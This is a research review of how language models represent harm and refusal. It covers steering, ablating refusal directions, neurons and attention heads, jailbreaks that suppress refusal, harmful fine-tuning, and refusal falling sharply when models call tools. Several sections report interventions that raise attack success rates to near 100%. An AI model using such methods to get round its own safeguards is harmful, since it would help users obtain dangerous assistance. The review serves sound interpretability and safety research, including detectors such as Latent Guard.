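Activations grouped by harm at the end of the instruction and by how the model was about to respond at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, but both of these groups sorted by harm in every model only at the last instruction token.

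The clusters alone don't prove that the later position encodes refusal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless by the end of the prompt. In that case, the activations at the later position would still represent harm, but incorrectly.

### The reply inversion task

To test this, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the last instruction token and a refusal direction from those at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Yet adding either one to a harmless instruction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse it, so an ordinary steering experiment can't distinguish the two directions.

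Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging a request harmful would lead to an affirmative reply. They rewrote each instruction as a statement of what the user wants, such as making a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A direction that makes a request seem more harmful should now push the model towards "Certainly", whereas one that favours refusing words should push it towards "No". The researchers' slides give these results for a cake and a bomb:

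| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The clearest result comes from adding the harmfulness direction, which makes the model refuse a harmless request but answer "Certainly" when the user asks whether the same request could cause harm. A direction that only promoted certain words would not do both. The natural explanation is that adding the direction makes the model represent the request as harmful, and the model then responds as the context requires.

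The bomb example gives better evidence about the refusal direction than the cake example does. If that direction encoded a judgement of harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, but the answer changed to "No". The cake result is weaker evidence because the refusal direction promotes "No" anyway, so the answer could have stayed the same even if steering had also made the cake seem somewhat more harmful to the model. The task therefore shows that the directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction doesn't affect the judgement of harm. Neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would test that better.

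In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that "No" is an answer in this task rather than a refusal, since a model that truly refused would decline to say whether the cake could cause harm. The reader thought this might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's function, promoting words with a refusing meaning, and that the words depend on the context. They left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining to answer. If the prompt didn't ask for "Certainly" or "No", they expected the steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". On this account, the refusal direction is closely tied to writing the refusal, the last of the three steps, and may not represent a general decision to withhold help.

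These results count against the surface-response hypothesis, at least for the models tested, because changing the harm signal changes whether the model refuses. They can't distinguish between the new-role and rebuilding hypotheses. Zhao and colleagues chose to study instruction-tuned models, so their experiments don't show whether the base models already had the same harmfulness direction or, if they did, what it did in those models.

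### Jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and Latent Guard

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues observed this for some jailbreak prompts. At the last prompt token, the activations no longer resembled those for refused requests, but at the last instruction token they still resembled those for harmful ones. But *HARC* (2026), which fine-tunes models to couple the harm and refusal directions, reports that jailbreaks can suppress both.

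Harmful fine-tuning gave a similar result. Models trained to accept harmful instructions complied with them, but the signal for harmfulness hardly changed. The new-role hypothesis predicts this, but a representation rebuilt by safety fine-tuning could also survive harmful fine-tuning.

The researchers used the surviving signal in a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by the cluster it resembles at the last instruction token. On harmful prompts that used persuasion, such as a plausible justification, to get Qwen2 to comply, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. This was one of the comparisons most favourable to Latent Guard. Across the different kinds of jailbreak, the paper describes it as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3. To check for false alarms, the researchers separately tested harmless instructions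 that the models had wrongly refused. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later detector that uses internal features and can also monitor a response as the model writes it.

### Recognising harm with the refusal heads disabled

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by token position. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead disabled the attention heads that refusal seemed to depend on, which they selected with an existing algorithm. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With those heads disabled, they trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probe's direction is their recognition axis, which should contain information about harm but no signal to refuse.

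To find the refusal signal, they compared activations *h* with the heads on and off:

$$d_{\text{harmful}} = h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmful}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad d_{\text{harmless}} = h^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmless}} - h^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Disabling heads has side effects unrelated to refusal. These should appear in both differences, while the refusal signal should appear only in the first. A probe trained to separate the two sets of differences therefore relies on the refusal signal rather than the side effects, and its direction is the execution axis. The method assumes that the selected heads carry the whole refusal signal and no information about harm.

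Wu and colleagues then disabled the heads again and added the recognition axis at increasing strength, up to 20 times its starting level. The output became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. This is partly expected, because they had chosen heads whose removal stops refusals. The result shows that recognition depends on those heads to produce a refusal, but it does not show that recognition and refusal are unconnected in a normal model.

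With the heads working, the connection was strong in two of the three models. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that can be read as either innocent or sinister, such as how to make someone sleep, and added the recognition axis to the models' activations. The table shows how often the models took the sinister reading and how often they then refused.

| Model | Sinister reading, no steering | Sinister reading, steered | Refusals among steered sinister readings |
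|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

Making a prompt seem harmful nearly always produced a refusal in Mistral and Qwen, but Llama usually answered according to the dark interpretation and added a warning. Half of the prompts asked for a story or description, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama did not treat a dark story as a reason to refuse. If so, Llama may separate harmful subject matter from harmful requests, a distinction the recognition axis does not capture.

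Subtracting the recognition axis gave a matching pattern. On a set of plainly harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 44% to 98% in Mistral and from 18% to 94% in Qwen, but only from 2% to 24% in Llama. Subtracting the execution axis raised it to 76–82% in all three models. So refusal depended heavily on the recognition axis in Mistral and Qwen and much less in Llama. However, these interventions don't completely isolate either signal, because the two axes point in almost opposite directions in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9. Subtracting one there partly amounts to adding the other. Their cosine is close to that of random directions only in deep layers.

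Adding the execution axis also did not reliably cause refusal in every model. When it was added to harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset, which the models had never refused, Llama refused 96% of them, Mistral 42% and Qwen 18%. Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's refusal mechanism is more widely distributed. Their method may also have captured only part of that mechanism.

### Harm signals that remain when refusal fails

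Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the components that maintain a harm signal during a successful jailbreak. They started with about 10,000 jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept only those that succeeded where the plain version of the same request failed. This left 378 pairs of plain and jailbreak prompts for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

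The researchers computed a refusal direction from a middle layer, using Arditi and colleagues' method, and traced it back through the earlier layers to measure how much each attention head contributed to it. Of 416 heads in Llama 3, 118 responded differently to plain harmful prompts and harmless ones. Eighty of these responded about the same to the jailbreak version. The jailbreak reduced the response in 21 heads, mostly in the first few layers, and increased it in 17, mostly in middle layers. Llama 2 had a similar mixture.

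To test whether the reduced responses could explain the loss of refusal, Yin and colleagues similarly reduced the early heads' responses to plain harmful requests. In Llama 3, the attack success rate rose from about 0% to 99.5%, compared with 4.0% when they did this to 21 random heads. In Llama 2, it reached 83.7%, compared with 10.2% for random heads. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to stop most refusals, though real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

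Much of the signal in the middle layers remained during successful jailbreaks, averaging 56% of its strength for plain harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Removing the heads with increased responses reduced the remaining signal by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so other components must sustain most of it.

Yin and colleagues call this remaining signal a set of "robust harmful features", but the evidence that it represents harm is indirect. They traced it from a refusal direction, which may mix harm with refusal. The heads with increased responses reacted strongly to the jailbreak's template, the text added around the request. They reacted no more strongly than the suppressed heads to the harmful request itself, so they might detect manipulative wording instead of harm. Testing harmless requests inside the same templates would help settle this.

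A detector built on a wider set of such activations gives some support for that interpretation. On the jailbreak prompts in SALAD-Bench, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts, it reached a macro-F1 score of 0.976 in Gemma-2B, where 1 is perfect. Counting the model's own refusals as detections gave only 0.270. In Llama-2-7B the improvement was much smaller, from 0.581 to 0.649, so a model doesn't always retain a harm signal that this method can detect.

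### More than two directions

Arditi and colleagues' original results show that a single refusal direction doesn't fully explain refusal, although the experiments so far suggest a simple arrangement of one direction for harm, another for refusal and a link between them. After they removed the refusal direction from Llama-2-70B-Chat, the attack success rate was 62.9% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers give a model) but only 4.4% with the default one. For Qwen 72B the two figures were almost equal. Something other than the removed direction evidently helped Llama resist attacks when its system prompt was present.

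Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests but barely changed its responses to harmless ones. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as difference-in-means directions, or better, and lowered scores about 40% less on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

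They then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction works. Given *N* perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the region is the cone

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The weights *λ* can't be negative, since subtracting a refusal direction would push the model towards compliance. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions, so a model can have infinitely many refusal directions.

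Perpendicular directions may still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second. The second coordinate becomes 3, but it stays at 1 if researchers set the first coordinate to zero before that layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unchanged in all later layers. They found several refusal directions that pass it.

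The harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1. This shows that they differ, but not that they work independently. They are probably connected, because adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals.

Optimisation finds directions that can control refusal, but the model may not use all of them when it refuses an ordinary request. A network with thousands of dimensions probably offers many ways to disrupt or trigger the same behaviour. A five-dimensional cone is therefore evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the model naturally uses five refusal signals.

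*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These covered safety topics, such as hate speech and help with crime, as well as questions too vague to answer and requests the model lacked the ability to fulfil. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

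Steering along any of these 11 directions had almost the same effect on the refusal rate. Stronger steering made the model refuse more of the prompts it should refuse and more of those it should answer, in similar proportions. But some directions led the model to refuse by citing a policy, while others led it to ask for missing information or deflect the question. If the researchers had measured only the refusal rate, the directions would have looked like a single mechanism.

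Removing directions showed a larger difference. Without the safety direction, the model stopped refusing most safety-related requests but still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the vague, unsupported and similar categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals broadly.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features from a large learned set. They found that many kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features are specific to a topic or style. This fits Son and colleagues' finding that safety probes transfer well to refusals for lack of knowledge. The analysis covers only the position just before the response, so it describes how the model commits to refusing but may miss earlier differences in why it refuses.

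Models may represent harm in more varied ways than they represent safety refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction changes with the category of risk, while the refusal direction stays more consistent. The results of Joad and colleagues don't contradict this, because the largest differences they found were between safety refusals and other kinds of refusal. Plausibly, several representations of harm feed into a partly shared refusal mechanism. Safety fine-tuning might then connect some categories of harm to refusal more reliably than others, which would make a single answer for all categories misleading.

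### When the answer is a letter or a tool call

These steering results also depend on the output format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested models on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its tendency to refuse when it answered in its own words, but barely changed the probability of the correct letter when it only had to choose a letter. The multiple-choice format seems to bypass the refusal direction. Results for Qwen3-8B suggested the same pattern, but the samples were small and the differences slight.

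Tools create a similar problem with more serious consequences, because a model that calls a tool can carry out a harmful request instead of only explaining how to do it. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, presented the same harmful requests to eight models in several ways. In one version, the model had no tools and replied in text. In another, it could see the relevant tools but still had to reply in text. In the last, it was instructed to call the tool. The table shows how often the models refused and how well a harm direction computed from ordinary conversations separated harmful from harmless tool requests, measured by AUROC.

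| Model | Refused, no tools | Refused, tools visible | Refused, told to call tool | AUROC on tool requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% | 0.913 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 0.894 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 0.867 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 0.825 |
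| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% | 0.879 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 0.758 |

Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Just making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop. A system prompt that encouraged the model to act as an agent, with no tools available, had little consistent effect.

The harm signal weakened much less than refusal did. Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer than one in ten of the tool requests, but the direction derived from ordinary conversations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. Rodríguez and colleagues measured this at the last token before the response, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations group by whether the model refuses. That position evidently also carries information about harm, even when the model is about to comply.

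Where they could measure both at this position, the harm and refusal directions were also very similar, with cosines at 76% to 97% of the highest value that measurement noise allowed. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.1 in Llama 2, but they took their harmfulness direction from an earlier token. How separate harm and refusal look therefore depends on where researchers measure them, and possibly on the model.

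To see why refusals fell, Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with the same strength of harm signal in conversations and tool calls. A simplified model of the decision is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\bigl(k(h - \theta)\bigr)$$

where *h* is the strength of the harm signal, *θ* is the threshold at which the model refuses half the time and *k* determines how sharply refusal rises around it. With invented values of *k* = 3 and *h* = 1, a threshold of 0 gives a refusal probability of about 95%, and a threshold of 2 gives about 5%. The harm signal is the same in both cases.

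The real models showed this kind of shift. In all eight models, the refusal threshold for tool calls fell within the range of harm signals that the harmful requests produced. In ordinary conversation, five of the models had a threshold below that whole range, so they refused even the requests with the weakest harm signal. Refusal rates in the two settings differed most, by 43 to 98 percentage points, among the third of requests with the weakest signal.

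The models also represented harm somewhat differently in tool calls, so a higher threshold isn't the whole explanation. The cosine similarity between the harm directions for the two settings was only 0.22 to 0.71. In the seven models that use all their parameters for every token, Rodríguez and colleagues ablated the MLP neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting relative to the other. This weakened the signal in that setting more than ablating the neurons selected for the other setting or a random set. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent difference. The models therefore seem to use shared information about harm in both settings but carry it in partly different neurons.

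Some of the drop in refusals may come from the way the study measured them. The prompts for conversations and tool calls had to differ in wording. A language model judged whether text responses were refusals, while a program checked whether the model had called a harmful tool. Refusals also fell when tools were merely visible. The scoring method can't explain that drop if the same judge scored both sets of text, but the study also checked for tool calls in that condition, so a vague or harmless reply without a tool call could be labeled differently depending on the condition. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only finished models, so they couldn't tell which stage of training had produced the difference between conversations and tool calls.

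## Intervening on the same components in base and aligned models

A few studies have run the same intervention on a base model and its aligned version to see what training changed, with conflicting results. In one, altering a base model's harm-sensitive neurons hardly affected refusal, while in another, removing a small set of base-model components ended refusal completely.

### Moving a direction from one model to another

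In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed difference-in-means directions for refusal and truthfulness in base models and their aligned versions. They then tested the base models' directions in the aligned models, which allows the two concepts to be compared.

The truthfulness direction, which separates true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones, had a high cosine similarity between the base and aligned (Instruct) versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on the base model classified statements in the Instruct version about as well as the Instruct version's own probe, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on six test sets. The base model's direction also steered the Instruct version about as well as the Instruct version's own direction. It produced 66% to 90% of the largest possible shift between "TRUE" and "FALSE",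 compared with 62% to 88%.

The refusal directions were different. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both aligned versions, and it transferred poorly. The table gives refusal rates in percent, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Aligned model | Harmful, unaltered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, unaltered | Own direction added | Base direction added |
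|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu 3 supervised | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |

These are net rates, and Du and colleagues don't count flips in each direction. A fall from 98% to 1% still means at least 97 prompts flipped, but a fall from 98% to 95% could mean as few as three did.

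Two results don't fit the general pattern. Removing the base direction from Qwen worked nearly as well as removing Qwen's own direction. Adding the base direction made the supervised Llama model refuse 85% of harmless prompts but had little effect on the Instruct version. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced the Instruct version's tendency to refuse. That is hard to tell from these two Llama models, because the supervised model was trained on the Tülu 3 data and the Instruct version is Meta's own, so they differ in more than DPO.

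A low cosine would explain why removing the base direction has little effect. Suppose an activation consists only of a refusal signal of size *s*, along the aligned model's refusal direction. If the base model's direction has cosine *c* with it, removing the base direction leaves a signal of size

$$s\,(1 - c^2)$$

When the cosine *c* is 0.3, 91% of the signal remains. But the cosine is symmetric, so it can't explain why transfer might work from the aligned model to the base model and fail in reverse.

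The low cosine similarity between the two "refusal directions" may result from how they were computed. Base Llama-3.1-8B refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts must reflect subject matter and harmfulness much more than refusal. In the aligned model, the same calculation also picks up a strong refusal signal. The two directions may therefore represent partly different things, in which case their low cosine would not show that training had moved a single representation from one direction to another.

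Token position also matters. The Llama directions came from the fourth-last token of the prompt in the base model and the last token in the Instruct version. Zhao and colleagues found that directions computed at different tokens can differ greatly. Token position can't be the whole explanation, because both Gemma directions came from the last token and the transfer still failed.

In the base model, removing the base direction lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%, but adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. So the direction could induce refusals even though the model's existing refusals barely depended on it. Some of the new refusals may not be real, because the keyword list used to identify refusals includes "I don't", so a response beginning "I don't know" would count as one.

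The same study found the opposite asymmetry for factual knowledge. Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the aligned model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Training apparently kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones.

A single direction still influences aligned models at much larger scale. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) removed one direction from a 320-billion-parameter model. Its responses moved away from refusal on 546 of 799 paired prompts and toward refusal on 2.

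### Refusals before safety fine-tuning

The evidence for transfer from aligned models to base models comes mainly from *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their aligned versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals were already selective.

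In the Qwen and Gemma base models, removing the refusal direction largely eliminated refusals, whether the direction came from the base model or its aligned version. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests and many harmless ones. The aligned model's refusal direction therefore already had a causal effect on refusal in these two base models. Kissane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. This is closer to the new-role hypothesis than to rebuilding, but it doesn't quite fit either, because the direction already had a weaker form of that role before fine-tuning.

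However, these base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots, since both appeared after ChatGPT and web text now contains many of its refusals. A reader of the post also pointed out that Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, was pretrained partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5 was trained similarly, it is not strictly a base model.

LLaMA 1 avoids this problem, because its web data predates ChatGPT, and it gave different results. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Removing its refusal direction hardly changed how often it refused. Removing the same direction from Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, also failed to stop refusals, although removing Vicuna's own direction did stop them. Fine-tuning may have added a new refusal mechanism in Vicuna, or the base model, whose output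 was often incoherent, may have been too weak for a clean test.

In a reply to a reader, one of the post's authors reported that Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers. The model refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, possibly because it predicted that such an assistant would refuse. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends partly on the prompt, which may help explain why studies report such different rates for the same model. For base Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues measured 21% and Herring and colleagues measured 4%.

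### Neurons that respond to harm in both models

Herring and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of eight Llama and Qwen models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They applied the difference-in-means calculation to individual MLP neurons at the last prompt token and selected the 0.1% with the largest differences in either direction, after excluding neurons that were highly active on almost any prompt. They then set these neurons' activations to zero and measured refusals on about 100 harmful requests. The aligned models appear in two of the paper's comparisons, which used different numbers of prompts to select the neurons. All rates are percentages before and after ablation.

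| Model | Aligned, first comparison | Aligned, second comparison | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 → 34 | 43.4 → 20.2 | 2.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 → 47 | 57.6 → 26.3 | 4.0 → 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 → 34 | 88.9 → 5.1 | 4.0 → 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 → 18 | 72.7 → 12.1 | 12.1 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93 → 12 | 97.0 → 26.3 | 5.1 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 → 58 | 92.9 → 34.3 | 14.1 → 11.1 |
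| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 → 2 | 82.8 → 13.1 | 20.2 → 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 → 8 | 65.7 → 5.1 | 35.4 → 21.2 |

Ablation reduced refusals in every aligned model. For example, when asked how to pick a lock, the aligned Llama-3.2-1B refused, but it complied with the neurons off and refused again with their activations doubled. The base model never refused. It repeated the question when the neurons were unchanged, began to describe lock picking as a skill when they were off, and wrote about padlocks when their activations were doubled. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns existing structure into a gate for refusal.

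The unaltered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused 90% of requests in one comparison and 43.4% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set of prompts used to select neurons in the second comparison. But the choice of neurons can't affect a model in which no neuron has been altered. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt format, the length of the responses or the scoring. The refusal rate fell by a large amount after ablation in both comparisons, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain for the smaller Llama models.

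In Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most often, refusals also fell from 35.4% to 21.2%. That is a relative fall of 40%, compared with 92% in its aligned version. The effect therefore seems much stronger after training, but not absent before it. Steering the residual stream away from refusal sometimes had a larger effect on base models, cutting refusals from 20.2% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.1% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5-3B. The output became more repetitive, so poor text may have replaced some of the refusals. Still, the result resembles what Kissane and colleagues found in a smaller Qwen model, and it suggests that much of what controlled refusal in the base models lay outside the selected neurons.

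A language model graded the aligned models' responses for harmfulness. Ablation raised the scores by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models, so fewer refusals did not always lead to more useful harmful answers.

### Are they the same neurons?

The new-role hypothesis predicts that a component with little effect on refusal in the base model gains a strong effect in the aligned one. Herring and colleagues don't quite test this, because they selected neurons separately in each model and so ablated mostly different ones in the base and aligned versions. Only 17 of the top 200 neurons in the aligned Llama-3.2-1B were also among the top 200 in its base version. In Qwen2.5-3B the overlap was 28.

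An overlap of 17 out of 200 neurons is small but well above chance. In Llama-3.2-1B, most of the selected neurons were in the last three layers, which contain about 25,000 neurons. If the same number had been picked at random from those layers in each model, the two sets would have shared about one neuron. So training kept some of the neurons that respond most to harm in the top 200 but replaced most of them. The other 183 may still respond to harm, because a small change in a neuron's activations can move it out of the top 200.

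The evidence for preserved structure is mostly that the top neurons are at similar depths in both models. The last three layers contained 82% of the top neurons in the base Llama model and 87% in the aligned one. However, the same layers contained 81% to 89% of the top neurons for two unrelated tasks, naming capital cities and matching verbs to subjects. Late layers seem to contain large activation differences for almost any contrast between prompts, so finding the neurons there is weak evidence about harm or refusal.

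A simple experiment would test the prediction more directly. Researchers could take the neurons selected in the aligned model and ablate exactly those neurons in the base model, then repeat the test the other way round. Another approach is to copy activations between the two models while they process the same text. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this one layer at a time, with a base model and a version trained on human preferences. It measures the effect on

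$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt *x* and $y^-$ the rejected one. According to Herring and colleagues, the effects were concentrated in particular layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The measure covers preferences in general, so a version restricted to refusals and harmful answers would bear more closely on safety fine-tuning.

### A refusal circuit in base models

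*SafeEvo* starts from the behaviour it wants to explain. It gives every MLP unit a switch, or mask value *m*, and learns which units to keep while the model's weights stay fixed. In simplified form, the method minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(m) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(1-m) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first loss term trains the selected units to produce refusals when all other MLP units are off. The second trains the rest of the model to produce harmful answers when the selected units are off. The third keeps the selection small. The attention layers are unaffected. The training data consists of 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer.

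The selected units made up less than 1% of the total. The table gives refusal rates on harmful prompts from a different dataset:

| Model | Unaltered | Selected units only | Selected units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.04% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.15% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.63% | 100% | 0% |

The test used only 50 prompts, and the unaltered Mistral model refused just eight of them. The test also used an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, because the base version didn't follow the instruction format reliably. Only two of the three results therefore concern base models.

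On a second dataset, HarmBench, removing the units again nearly eliminated refusals and raised the share of unsafe responses from 48% to 91% in Llama and from 33% to 89% in Qwen. The models must still have been writing fairly coherent text, since gibberish would probably count as safe. Removing random units left the share at 49% in Llama but raised it to 64% in Qwen, where it had also eliminated many refusals.

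### Why the two results disagree

A low baseline refusal rate explains part of the disagreement. In Herring and colleagues' experiments, base Llama-3.1-8B refused only 4% of harmful requests, so no ablation could have reduced its refusals by much. The base Llama model in *SafeEvo* refused about half.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, and its results suggest that the way each study chose its neurons matters as well as the baseline. The model refused 20.2% of harmful requests in one study and 35% to 61% in the other, depending on the dataset. Removing the neurons with the largest activation differences eliminated only a fifth of its refusals, while removing the neurons that *SafeEvo* selected eliminated almost all of them. However, *SafeEvo* also removed a larger share of the neurons, which could explain some of the difference.

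An invented example shows how both results could be right. Suppose that a neuron's contribution to the refusal score is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight:

| Neuron | Activation, harmful prompt | Activation, harmless prompt | Weight on refusal | Effect of zeroing it on the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base model | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| A, aligned model | 5 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
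| B, base model | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

Neuron A responds to harm in both models but gains its influence on refusal only through training. A method that compares activations would find A in both models and correctly show that its effect had grown, but it would miss B, which is equally active on both prompts. A method that optimises for refusal would select B in the base model, because removing B reduces refusal more than removing A does, even though B carries no information about harm.

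Something like neuron B exists in at least one other task. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons were about equally active on every question, so they helped the model answer but carried little information about which answer was right.

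Both refusal studies set neurons to zero, and *SafeEvo* used random neurons as its control. That control can't show whether refusal depends on what the selected neurons encode about harm or only on their being active. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values on harmless prompts would distinguish these possibilities.

The two studies also test different claims. Herring and colleagues mainly test whether the selected neurons are necessary for refusal. *SafeEvo* also tests whether its units are sufficient, but only after optimising for both properties. A base model may be able to refuse in many ways without relying heavily on any one of them. The direction that Du and colleagues found in the base model fits this description, since adding it caused many refusals but removing it prevented few.

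### Finding a circuit or building one

*SafeEvo* might have selected the units that the base model uses when it refuses. Alternatively, optimisation might have combined units that do other things into a circuit that produces refusals.

A mask, which switches off some of a network's weights, can by itself create an ability that the network never had. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) kept a transformer's weights at their random starting values and learned only which ones to switch off. The resulting network translated text with a score of 29.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. With pretrained word embeddings it reached 34.14, or 98% of the score of a small transformer trained in the usual way.

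The mask in *SafeEvo* could in principle hold everything needed to write a stock refusal. In Llama-3-8B, the method chose 10,376 units from about 1.05 million, and specifying such a choice takes about 84,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. A stock refusal takes up less than 100 bytes. On the program-length scale that Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed, the mask is itself a short program that makes the model refuse.

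Optimisation can't have used all that capacity. It ran for only 50 updates on 100 prompts, and the resulting circuit also worked on prompts from another dataset. The base models already refused many of those prompts, so the method may well have found units that contribute to existing refusals, though it may also have added units that don't.

The circuits were not unique. Separate extractions from the same checkpoint produced circuits that all refused, but they had an average overlap of only 0.26. This is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

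$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{s}{2 - s}$$

The second form holds for circuits of equal size, where *s* is the fraction of each circuit's units that also belong to the other. An overlap of 0.26 means that two circuits share about 41% of their units. Random selections would share only about 1%, so the extractions agree far more than chance would predict, but more than half of each circuit still depends on the run.

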